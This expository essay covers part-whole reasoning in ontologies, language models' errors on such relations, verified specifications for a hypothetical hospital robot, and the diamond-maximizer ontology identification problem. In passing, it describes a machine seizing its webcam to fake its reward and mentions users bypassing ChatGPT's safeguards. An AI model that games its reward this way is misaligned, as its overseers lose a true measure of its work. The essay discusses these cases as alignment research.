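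The claims below are invented, but they are the sort of answers a model might give about a symphony orchestra.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The scroll is part of the neck and the neck is part of the violin, so the scroll is part of the violin. | Passes |
| The hand is part of the violinist and the violinist is part of the orchestra, so the hand is part of the orchestra. | Fails check 2 |
| The string section is part of the orchestra, and the orchestra is part of the string section. | Fails check 1 |
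| Every movement is a symphony. | Fails check 3: a movement is part of a symphony |
| Every violin is an amount of wood. | Fails check 3: a violin consists partly of wood |
| The reed is part of the flute. | Passes |
| The lid is part of the harpsichord and the harpsichord is part of the museum's collection, so the lid is part of the collection. | Fails check 2 |

OntoClean's unity tags would also rule out the link from violins to amounts of wood, for the same reason they rule out the link from oceans to amounts of water. They may not rule out the link from movements to symphonies, because both are wholes and could easily have compatible tags.

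The claim about the reed passes every check, although flutes don't have reeds. Like the false link between mobility scooters and bicycles, it has the right form, and only someone who knows about flutes would notice the mistake.

The harpsichord lid may be a false alarm. Winston and colleagues discuss a similar case, the head of a statue in an Etruscan collection. The head may well be an item in the collection, but that depends on how the museum counts its items and doesn't follow from the other two claims. A conclusion that fails check 2 may still be true, but it needs separate support.

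Part links between classes can form a cycle without any error. For example, a subcommittee is a committee that is part of a larger committee, so the class Committee has a part link to itself, although no committee is a proper part of itself. If the cycle is between particular things, it must be either an error or a case of two names for one thing.

### Part-whole answers from language models

Köhler and Neuhaus found that part-whole relations appeared less often in ChatGPT's answers than subclass and instance relations, though they give no counts. They also asked about a duck sitting on a table, and ChatGPT's answer was that no object is the sum of the two, which goes against unrestricted sums. But when they asked directly, its answer was that there may be a "conceptual construct" made up of both, which would be abstract rather than physical.

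Köhler and Neuhaus infer that in ChatGPT's scheme concrete things can be parts of abstract ones, and that different theories of parts may apply to different categories. That is a lot to conclude from one example. Asking about a duck-table encourages the model to find something the phrase could refer to. The parts of a conceptual construct might also be the *ideas* of a duck and a table, in which case no actual duck is part of anything abstract.

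In another conversation, ChatGPT treated a bouquet built from a LEGO set as two objects, the set and the bouquet. If a brick fell off, the set would be incomplete but the bouquet would still be intact. If both consist of the same bricks before that happens, this answer conflicts with extensionality, as does treating a statue and its clay as two things with the same parts.

Larger experiments on parts are rare. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, call the part-whole relation "significantly understudied". They tested GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 on pairs of parts and wholes, including 1,026 parts of 576 objects from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They first asked questions like "Is the wheel a part of the car?" If the model answered correctly, they asked whether the car is a part of the wheel. A model passed a pair only if it got both questions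 right.

GPT-4 did best, but it passed on only 69% of the ConceptNet pairs when they were posed as questions and 66% when they were posed as statements to judge true or false. The researchers suggest that ConceptNet's more technical parts may have made the test harder. They also had GPT-4 list the parts of 847 objects, then tested whether it recognised its own 11,627 answers as parts. It passed on 81% of them as questions and 75% as statements.

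The lists were much better than those scores suggest. Proietti and Lenci checked about 4,000 of GPT-4's listed parts by hand and judged 97.5% correct. Asking this model to list parts was therefore more reliable than asking it to confirm them. The reverse questions are still useful, because a "yes" in both directions creates a cycle that the first check can find.

Some errors in the lists were other relations mistaken for parthood. For "temple", the models named particular temples, such as Hagia Sophia and Luxor, which are instances rather than parts. The third check would miss these errors because it examines only subclass links.

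A prompt can also introduce this sort of confusion. *Meronymic Ontology Extraction via Large Language Models* (2025) extracts part links from product reviews with a prompt whose worked examples count a colour as part of a finish and settings as part of a camera. Winston and colleagues treat such cases as attributes rather than parts, like the height of a tower. Under the prompt's broader use of "part", an instruction to remove every part of the camera before cleaning it would also apply to the settings.

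Two further studies tested older or smaller models. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) compared six models with people in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* and found that the models did significantly worse on all six relations, including part-whole and kind-of. They note that people can also confuse these two relations, since a table is a kind of furniture and English speakers can also call it part of the furniture.

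Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to identify how two words are related from their vectors, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents them. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three language models on these relations, after subtracting the score a classifier achieved with random vectors. The ranges cover both orders of the words in a pair.

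| Test | Part-whole | Kind-of |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the relation | 0.21–0.27 | 0.22–0.25 |
| Naming it correctly in both directions | 0.07 | 0.17–0.18 |

The classifier recognised part-whole pairs about as well as kind-of pairs, but it was worse at telling which word named the whole. It had about 700 part-whole pairs of word meanings to learn from, compared with more than 7,000 kind-of pairs, which could explain some of the gap.

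Proietti and Lenci found another irregularity in the vectors of Llama 2's chat version. For each of four categories (vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds), they averaged the differences between the vectors for parts and wholes. Part-whole pairs matched their own category's average well, scoring 32 to 44, but scored only −2 to 9 against the other categories' averages. A car's wheel and a bird's wing are both components in Winston and colleagues' scheme, so the model's vectors seem to group parts by subject rather than by kind of parthood.

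None of these experiments tested whether a model would infer that a musician's hand is part of an orchestra. Proietti and Lenci left out transitivity because its theoretical status is unclear, while Cao and colleagues describe the part-of relation as not transitive. Anyone testing transitivity would need to settle that disagreement before marking any answers wrong.

### Whose theory of parts?

Ordinary speech may not follow any single theory of parts, so a model that violates an axiom may only be using "part" as people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes objections to all three axioms. Reflexivity makes everything part of itself, but biologists use "part" for an organism's functional subunits, and no organism is a functional subunit of itself. Antisymmetry rules out two different things being part of each other, but Thomson argues that a statue and its clay are. Frege objected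 to the idea that a mountain could be part of a proposition about it, because by transitivity every piece of lava in Etna would then be part of the proposition that Etna is higher than Vesuvius.

A common reply is that many of these examples use a narrower relation than parthood. A *direct* part of a direct part needn't be a direct part of the whole, and the same is true of functional parts. This solution differs from Winston and colleagues', and some philosophers prefer a third.

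| Account | Is the hand part of the orchestra? | Links the ontology needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Part" has several kinds. | It doesn't follow. | A separate link for each kind |
| Parthood is one broad relation. | Yes, but not directly. | "Part of" and "direct part of" |
| Membership isn't parthood at all. | No. | "Part of" and "member of" |

People can easily switch between these accounts in conversation, but a specification has to use only one. The stage robot could put out the right number of chairs under any of them, as long as its instruction and its ontology use the same one. If the instruction uses "part" to mean "member", but the software treats parthood as one broad relation, the robot will again put out chairs for the musicians' hands. A failed check therefore shows that a claim doesn't fit the chosen theory, and someone still has to decide whether the model made a mistake or used the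 word differently. Asking the model about members, components and materials by name would avoid some of this ambiguity.

The choice also matters for sums. Suppose the robot must not lift any object heavier than 20 kg, and it picks up two 15 kg drums at once. With unrestricted sums, the pair is a 30 kg object and the robot has broken the rule. If the pair is only a conceptual construct, like the duck and the table, it has no weight and the rule doesn't apply to it. A limit on the robot's total load would work under either theory.

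## A hospital robot's specification: which defects the checks find and miss

Proving that a robot will never exceed its lifting limit makes the limit more reassuring, but the proof relies on the classes in the concept hierarchy. If a link between classes is wrong, the proof can be worthless even though every step is valid.

### What a proof of safety covers

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative guarantee that it will meet a safety specification. The guarantee holds relative to a world model, because people mostly care about outcomes rather than outputs. Without a world model, a verifier could prove that a delivery robot opens its drawer when someone enters a code, but not that the right patient gets the tablets.

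In one example, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a household robot that cleans rooms, brings people things and must not harm anyone. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague and warn that an easier substitute may match it in normal situations but stop matching once a system optimises for the substitute.

They rate the three components on separate scales. A world model written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 out of 5, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. A specification reaches level 5 out of 7 if AI writes the parts and people audit all of them. A verifier reaches level 10, the top of its scale, if its proof is short enough for people to read and check. A robot could therefore have a level-10 proof that it meets a specification under which children get adult doses.

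Their scheme does allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A robot that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90%. This calculation covers wrong predictions but not wrong definitions. If the hierarchy puts children among the patients who get adult doses, the world model can correctly predict that a child will get an adult dose, and the specification will still permit it.

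### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work of this kind since mid-2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for its methods. ARIA cancelled this part because, by November 2025, general-purpose models had improved much faster than Dalrymple expected. Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The agency moved the £18 million set aside for the team to software tools for modelling and proof.

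ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on software that controls physical systems, which would include a hospital robot. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, instead lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a provably secure firewall. Engineers can define most of the terms in a firewall's specification themselves, such as "packet" and "port". A hospital robot's specification needs words like "patient" and "child", whose meanings engineers don't control, so success with firewalls would be weak evidence that the method works on a ward.

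In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, argues that as AI scales up the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann wants tools that help people write these together with AI and find hidden assumptions and edge cases. A concept hierarchy is one such assumption. The programme is also developing a common mathematical language for combining different kinds of model, such as differential equations and models of random processes. Ammann calls this language a "meta-ontology", but it won't determine how to classify particular concepts, such as whether a wheelchair is furniture.

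### Specifications written by language models

People who ask for software in ordinary language may not get what they meant. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls this the "intent gap" and argues that AI-generated code makes it far larger. Lahiri proposes turning the request into something checkable, such as a few tests that rule out likely misunderstandings or a full formal specification.

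A language model that writes a specification can leave out a requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

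Their benchmark includes 182 faulty pairs of requirement and specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In one, the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the specification describes removing the last. The programs in all 182 pairs pass verification.

To find such mismatches, Amster and colleagues have one model translate the specification back into English without access to the requirement. A second model then compares this translation with the original English requirement. This keeps the requirement from biasing the translation. On the Dafny pairs, the method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications. These rates average 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model given the requirement and specification together. About half of these pairs were faulty. If only one specification in 20 were faulty,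 about 37% of those the method rejected would actually be faulty.

The method could easily miss a bad hierarchy. Suppose the requirement is "give medicines only to patients" and the formal version uses a class called Patient. The back-translation will probably be "the robot gives medicines only to patients", which matches the requirement no matter what is under Patient in the hierarchy. The mismatch would appear only if the first model were given the hierarchy and described its consequences.

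In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 164 small programming problems. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted every correct example and couldn't prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed on 1%. These scores partly measure how well models write proofs. Even when experts wrote the specifications, the best model could prove that they accepted all the correct examples for only 30% of the problems. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

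A program can also mislead the model that is supposed to help check it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had newer models, including GPT-5.5, write specifications when given a requirement and a program that might be wrong. Their benchmark has 1,403 C programs, 903 of them incorrect. A faithful specification should make verification fail on an incorrect program. Some of the generated specifications let incorrect programs pass, either because they were too weak to exclude the bug or because they described what the program did instead of what it should do. More elaborate prompts didn't fully solve this. A method based on reasoning about the programs in ordinary language was better at predicting which ones met their requirements.

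The same thing could happen to a hierarchy. If a hospital's existing software treats whoever is at a bedside as the patient, a model that reads the software first may write "every person is a patient".

### World models written by language models

Researchers often have language models write world models in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A PDDL file lists types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the conditions and effects of each action. The types can form a hierarchy, so a line such as "patient - person" makes patient a subclass of person.

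*Agent2World* (2025) uses a benchmark that first tests whether standard software can read the generated file, then measures how closely its text matches a reference file. The similarity score is

1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer file)

Reversing "patient - person" to "person - patient" takes at most 16 edits. In a file of 2,000 characters, the score would still be at least 0.99, although every person would now be a patient. The benchmark also compares the files' predicates and the parameters, preconditions and effects of their actions, but one reversed link might barely change those scores either.

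*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) improves the generated file with feedback from example problems and plans that should solve them. This should reveal a world model that is too strict, because a good plan will fail in it. A model that permits too much is harder to catch this way. For example, a plan that delivers tablets to a patient still works if the file counts visitors as patients.

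### Translating descriptions into DOLCE

Garbacz (2024), in *Large language models and foundational ontologies*, tested whether GPT-4 could translate short English descriptions into logic using the categories of DOLCE, the upper ontology that Guarino's group aligned with WordNet. Garbacz started from six situations that experts had already formalised, such as a flower changing colour or one teacher replacing another. GPT-4 supplied seven similar texts for each, most of them invented, although Garbacz had asked for real quotations from philosophers. Garbacz then showed GPT-4 one of the experts' translations and asked it to translate a similar text in the same way.

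Of the 42 translations, 38 were well formed. A theorem prover found one of these inconsistent and the other 37 consistent both internally and with DOLCE. Garbacz then judged whether each of the 37 conveyed the meaning of the English text.

| Situation | Adequate translations | Average similarity to the expert's text |
|---|---|---|
| A table loses a leg, then is destroyed | 4 of 6 | 0.91 |
| One teacher replaces another | 0 of 5 | 0.73 |
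| A flower changes colour | 5 of 5 | 0.96 |
| A man walks faster, then runs | 7 of 7 | 0.92 |
| A man turns back on the way to a station | 7 of 7 | 0.96 |
| The rules of marriage change | 0 of 7 | 0.80 |

Fourteen translations were consistent with DOLCE but inadequate. One concerned a marriage contract that only a court or certain legal conditions could end. The translation had terms for the court's decision and the conditions, but left out that they could end the contract.

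The zero for teachers shows little about whether GPT-4 could formalise a role such as Teacher or the hospital robot's Patient, because GPT-4's supposedly similar texts for that case included "the only thing that is constant is change", which has nothing to do with roles. The perfect score for flowers is also limited evidence, because the texts were almost the same sentence about a tulip, a daisy or a poppy, and GPT-4 could reuse the expert's translation with a different flower. Garbacz was the only judge of meaning and concedes that the criterion was vague. A current model may do much better.

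### A constructed example

In this invented example, a language model writes a concept hierarchy for a robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards, and engineers attach rules to the classes. The first five rows of the table contain deliberate defects. The last row contains a link that OntoClean flags even though it does no harm here. Each row assumes the other defects are already fixed.

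| Link or gap | Tags (child under parent) | OntoClean result | Rule | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person under Patient | +R under ~R | Rigidity clash | Give medicines only to patients. | Give a patient's tablets to a visitor |
| Drip Bag under Amount of Saline | +U under ~U | Unity clash | Fill an order with any amounts that add up to the right volume. | Bring two half-used bags instead of a new one |
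| Child Patient under Adult-Dose Patient | ~R under ~R | Passes | Bring adult-dose patients the standard adult dose. | Bring a four-year-old an adult dose |
| Wheelchair under Pushable Furniture | +R under +R | Passes | Push pushable furniture aside if it blocks the way. | Push aside a wheelchair with a patient in it |
| No class for Visitor | None | Not tested | Stay a metre away from patients and staff. | Brush past a visitor |
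| Tablet under Medicine | +R under ~R | Rigidity clash | Keep medicines locked up until delivery. | Lock up the tablets, as it should |

The checks find two of the five defects and raise one needless flag. The example was designed to show different kinds of defect, so these numbers don't estimate how often OntoClean would succeed on a real hierarchy. The checks could have found anywhere from none to all five, depending on how many of the defects were links like Person under Patient rather than wrong doses.

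**Person under Patient.** The link is the wrong way round, since every patient is a person. In logic, the rule about medicines is

GivesMedicineTo(x) → Patient(x), for every person x.

If every person is a patient, the right-hand side is always true, so every possible robot obeys the rule, including one that gives the tablets to the first person it meets. A verifier would report success, as it does for the sorting program that returns an empty list. The harm from this link depends on the rule. If the rule were "give way to patients", the robot would give way to everyone, which would only make it slow.

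Placing **Drip Bag under Amount of Saline** is the same mistake as placing oceans under amounts of water. The identity criteria conflict too, because half an hour into a treatment the bag is the same but holds a different amount of saline. Replacing the link with "every full drip bag *contains* an amount of saline" solves the problem, and the rule about adding up volumes no longer applies to bags.

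OntoClean does not catch the mistake of placing Child Patient under Adult-Dose Patient. Both classes are anti-rigid, because children grow up and patients go home. Both also inherit their identity and unity criteria from Person, and both depend on someone providing care. The link is true of some teenagers, which may be why a model would write it. A pharmacist would notice the mistake immediately. A logical reasoner could find it if the file stated that adult-dose patients weigh at least 50 kg and someone entered a child patient who weighs 16 kg.

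**Wheelchair under Pushable Furniture.** Here, "pushable furniture" is tagged as a lasting kind of thing, on the assumption that it means furniture built to roll aside, such as a folding screen on wheels. An analyst could instead read it as furniture the hospital currently allows the robot to push. That class is anti-rigid, because the hospital could change its policy, so Wheelchair would clash with it. But Folding Screen would clash with it too, so the analyst would still have no reason to treat the wheelchair differently.

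**The missing Visitor class.** OntoClean compares the classes at the two ends of a link, and a missing class has no link to compare. In Guarino and Welty's example, an assumption about identity exposed a missing class above Caterpillar and Butterfly, but that doesn't help here because the class Person already covers visitors for as long as they exist. A competency question such as "Who might be in the corridor?" would be more likely to reveal the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to safety. The omission breaks this condition, but someone has to think of visitors to notice.

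OntoClean flags the link that places Tablet under Medicine. If "medicine" means whatever the hospital is using to treat people, the flag is correct, because medicine is then a role, like Food in Guarino and Welty's taxonomy. A tablet that passes its expiry date is still a tablet, but the hospital can no longer use it as medicine, so the link isn't a necessary one. The flag is needless here only because this robot's world model covers a single shift, and the pharmacy loads only tablets that will remain usable throughout it. Deleting the link would make things worse, because the rule about locking up medicines would no longer cover tablets. It is safer to define Medicine as anything made for treating patients, which makes the class rigid and removes the conflict.

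### Would ordinary tests be enough?

OntoClean misses the defects involving the child and the wheelchair, but a trial run could expose either one without any tags. A single test with a child patient could show the robot bringing the child an adult dose, and a single test with an occupied wheelchair could reveal the other defect.

But tests cover only the situations people try. A person who forgot about visitors when reviewing the hierarchy may forget them again when planning the trial, and a simulator built from the same world model can't produce a visitor. Rare situations are also easy to miss. If the pharmacy has two half-used drip bags on the shelf for one delivery in 1,000, 500 independent test deliveries have about a 61% chance of missing it.

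Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. They add that test results apply only while conditions stay the same. Drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and visitors might start to walk closer to a robot once it is familiar.

Dalrymple says in the ARIA interview that a proof has to hold in every case, not just in the test cases. That means every case in the world model, so if the model leaves out visitors to the ward, the proof doesn't cover them. Testing is better than proof at finding this defect, because a trial on a real ward will probably include a visitor on the first day.

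OntoClean has a more modest advantage over testing. An analyst can use it before anyone has built the robot, and each flag identifies the faulty link. A failed test might show that the robot gave tablets to the wrong person, but the cause could be the hierarchy, the camera or the map of the ward.

Engineers can also combine the two approaches. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. Engineers could do this for every subclass link by comparing the specification with and without it. For Child Patient, the case would be a child who gets an adult dose only if the link is present, and a pharmacist could reject the link without knowing anything about rigidity. For Tablet, it would be a tablet that the robot leaves unlocked if the link is absent, which is a good reason to keep the tablet under the rule.

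This method can't reveal the missing Visitor class, because there is no link to remove. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring a system while it runs, with a backup that can stop it safely if the world model appears to be wrong. A person who is neither a patient nor staff would be a clear sign of such an error, provided the robot's software can leave someone unclassified. If it has to label everyone as one or the other, it may label the visitor as staff and let them open the medicine drawer.

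## The diamond maximizer: keeping a goal fixed when the world model changes

The hospital robot's engineers chose its classes, so they could correct a bad one. A machine that learns its own world model may later replace it with a better one, and the new model may not contain the classes named in the machine's goal. This problem is called ontology identification, and its standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make diamonds.

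### A goal that looks easy to define

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a description of a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The program may use unlimited computing power, so the task is only to specify what it should compute. If nobody can specify even this program, the complexity of human values isn't the only reason it is hard to give machines human goals.

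Yudkowsky measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom has six protons and any number of neutrons, and it adds to the score for as long as it stays bonded in this way. The definition also counts the central carbon atom of neopentane, a gas, because that atom is bonded to four others. But only one in five of the gas's carbon atoms counts, compared with nearly all of those in a large diamond, so the machine would still do best by making diamond, which is all Yudkowsky requires.

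In a simpler version of the problem, the computer is sealed off from the physical world and the machine meets no other agents like itself. Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining difficulty is then probably ontology identification. In a comment on the page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that making diamonds is much easier to specify than the goals people really care about.

### Looking for diamonds inside a prediction program

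*Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could predict what it will sense next, given its actions. It favours the programs that have predicted best so far and chooses the actions they predict will bring the most reward. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*.

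This works for reward because every program has to predict the machine's inputs, and reward is one of them. Programs don't have to predict an amount of diamond. A program that correctly predicts the next webcam image may contain a model of every atom in the room, but that model could be in any format, and another program could make the same predictions in a completely different way.

No general rule can derive an amount of diamond from an arbitrary program. Arbital's extreme example is a program that simulates a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has some reason to predict the webcam's images. To count the diamonds in the machine's surroundings, the programmers' code would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even this would work only if the civilisation had already worked out the number.

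Rewarding the machine for pictures of diamonds wouldn't solve this, because it could take control of the webcam and show itself those pictures. De Blanc objects to reward signals in general for the same reason. People want certain changes in the world, and a reward is only a proxy that an agent may learn to manipulate.

The programmers may therefore know neither what diamond ultimately consists of nor how the machine represents it. According to Arbital, not knowing the representation will probably cause trouble first, because a machine could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics. Code written for the old representation would then stop working.

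### A machine that can only believe in atoms

One response is to restrict the worlds that the machine can consider. Suppose its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a version called AIXI-atomic that considers only worlds made of indivisible atoms, described in a fixed format. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and each has a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers can measure the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

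AIXI-atomic then works as follows:

1. It gives each possible world of atoms a starting probability.
2. It works out what the webcam would record in each world.
3. It adjusts the probabilities as real images arrive.
4. For each action, it calculates the expected amount of diamond over some finite period.
5. It takes the action with the highest result.

When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, AIXI-atomic can't conclude that carbon atoms have parts, because it can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. It has to find one that would still produce the new data. According to Arbital, the simplest such world contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world that houses this computer. It is unclear what it would do as a result, and it might never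 make a diamond in our world.

Adding nuclear worlds to the list of hypotheses isn't enough to fix this. If the code finds no type-6 objects in those worlds, it gives them a score of zero whatever the machine does. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 99.9999% to being in a nuclear world. One action would make a million tonnes of real diamond there, and another would make a single gram in the unlikely world of indivisible atoms. The first action has an expected score of zero, so the machine chooses the second. As Arbital points out, it behaves exactly as if it assigned nuclear worlds a probability of zero.

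### Rebinding

After the discovery, a person who wanted diamonds would instead decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on wanting the same stones. Arbital calls this change "rebinding" and describes finding a general formula for it as an open problem.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that an agent that learns X consists of Y should, by default, value Y as it valued X. For example, someone who values warmth may learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair that the universe contains only moving particles and no heat, or they could accept that the motion *is* heat and keep valuing warmth. The second response follows the rule, but logic doesn't require it, because an agent that stops caring about warmth is just as consistent as one that starts caring about moving particles. A machine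 would therefore need the rule as part of its design, since it couldn't derive the rule from better physics.

The rule is harder to apply if X turns out to be two things, as when someone who values "heat" discovers that chilli peppers and fireplaces are hot in different ways. It gives no answer if X doesn't exist. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the example of a machine that has to find someone's sister and learns that the person has no sister. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is a group of problems. Some arise when a model becomes more or less detailed, and others when the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a harmless gesture is an insult in another country.

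Even carbon, a fairly easy case, involves a choice. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. It counts as carbon under Yudkowsky's definition, which allows any number of neutrons. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have written that clause, so their machine would have to decide for itself whether carbon-14 counts.

If an atom inside a diamond doesn't count as carbon, it drops out of the score, and so do its four neighbours, because each is then bonded to only three carbon atoms. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has one more neutron than carbon-12. If only carbon-12 counted, an atom would score only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, which has a probability of 0.989⁵, or about 95%. A natural diamond would lose about 5% of its score, and the machine would have a reason to break up existing diamonds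 and sort their atoms.

That choice matters little to most people, but Arbital compares it to the question of whether chimpanzees are persons, meaning beings we should care about a lot. Someone who has met only typical people and obvious non-people, such as rocks, doesn't need to know exactly where the category ends. Once they learn that minds have parts, they can redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy but lack recursive language, so any precise definition will either include them or leave them out. Learning more about chimpanzee brains may not settle which definition is right, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter.

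A formula for rebinding would therefore involve moral decisions. Arbital suggests separating out the part of the problem that doesn't involve them. For example, researchers could ask how a machine should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and how it could recognise the borderline cases that people should decide.

### Four ways to find diamond in a new model

The first proposal is to restrict the form of the world model without fixing its physics. A dynamic Bayesian network, for instance, represents how events cause later events. It can describe very different worlds, but a programmer can still search it for the cause of an image, which isn't possible in an arbitrary program. In a richer language, the best model of the world might list its categories, including diamond. However, the machine might still explain its observations with a network that simulates some other program,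 and diamond would then be as hard to find as before.

The programmers could also describe diamond by its structure and have the machine search for a match whenever its world model changed. Arbital's sample description covers things with six each of three kinds of smaller part, apparently electrons, protons and neutrons, where each thing shares parts of the first kind with four similar things. But requiring six neutrons limits the search to carbon-12, even though Yudkowsky's definition includes every isotope of carbon. Whoever wrote the description probably didn't mean to exclude the other isotopes, and the machine would have no way to detect that.

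A third method is to show the machine pictures of diamonds and tell it to make more of whatever caused them. Every picture has many causes, including the camera and the photographer, so the machine would have to work out which one the programmers meant. Arbital mentions a stranger difficulty that Christiano raised. A distant superintelligence could run many simulations of the machine, all receiving the same pictures. If the machine couldn't rule out being one of these simulations, it might conclude that the superintelligence was the most likely cause of the pictures.

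Finally, the machine could ask its programmers. Arbital recommends this over having the machine average over the possible meanings, especially when they call for different actions. But the machine must be able to find its programmers in the new model. If it defines them as beings made of indivisible carbon atoms, it will find no programmers there, just as it will find no diamonds. Defining them as the cause of the machine's own code would be safer, because that definition doesn't mention atoms.

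An unsigned commenter on Arbital's page objects that realistic designs wouldn't tie words to parts of a fixed model. Whatever process taught the machine the word "programmer" could teach it the word again under the new physics. The commenter thinks the diamond example seems hard mainly because it tempts people to write definitions by hand, which everyone agrees is a dead end for more complicated goals.

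This objection is good where ordinary usage already covers the new case. A machine that had learned "carbon" from chemistry books would also have learned that chemists count carbon-14 as carbon. The objection is weaker for things nobody has discussed yet, and for chimpanzees, where usage is divided. The commenter also accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

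### De Blanc's translation between two models

De Blanc proposes a way to carry a goal from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁, without using the names of anything in either. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. The agent has the same actions and sensors in both models.

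1. Write each model as matrices. For each action *x*, T₀ˣ contains the probabilities of moving from each old state to each other one. A₀ contains the probability of each observation in each old state. T₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new model.
2. Introduce a map φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states, and a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes the other way. They needn't be exact inverses.
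3. Predict the result of each action in the new model by a detour: translate the state with φ, apply the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the predicted observations too.
4. Choose the two maps that make the total error as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

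The error in the fourth step is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. For true probabilities *p* and approximate ones *q*, it is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when they match. D adds this up over the columns of each matrix. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both observation terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows the accompanying text.)

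De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the one at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. This is the best φ from ten runs, with an extra column for an invented goal that makes the four old squares worth 0, 1, 2 and 3:

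| New square | Old square, according to φ | Value for "stand at the right end" | Value if old squares are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent will go to the right end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

The map is much less accurate in the middle. If the agent moves left from square 3, the new model puts it on square 2 with certainty. Translating through the old model instead gives a 51% chance of square 1, a 35% chance of square 2 and a 13% chance of square 3. De Blanc says that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true at the ends, but the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time. The example works well partly because its goal concerns a square that the agent can recognise by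 sight.

### Where the method fails

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it is impractical for large models. If each of 20 sites may or may not hold a carbon atom, the model has 2²⁰ states, about a million, and a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. The method also doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors. Even in the corridor, the program sometimes settled on maps that were not the best available.

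More computing power wouldn't solve every problem. Suppose the programmers chose the right end of the old corridor because it has a charging socket, three steps from the door at the left end. In the new corridor, the socket is on square 4, but the method still sends the agent to square 5. The old utility function recorded which square was valuable but not why, so the translation can't take the socket into account.

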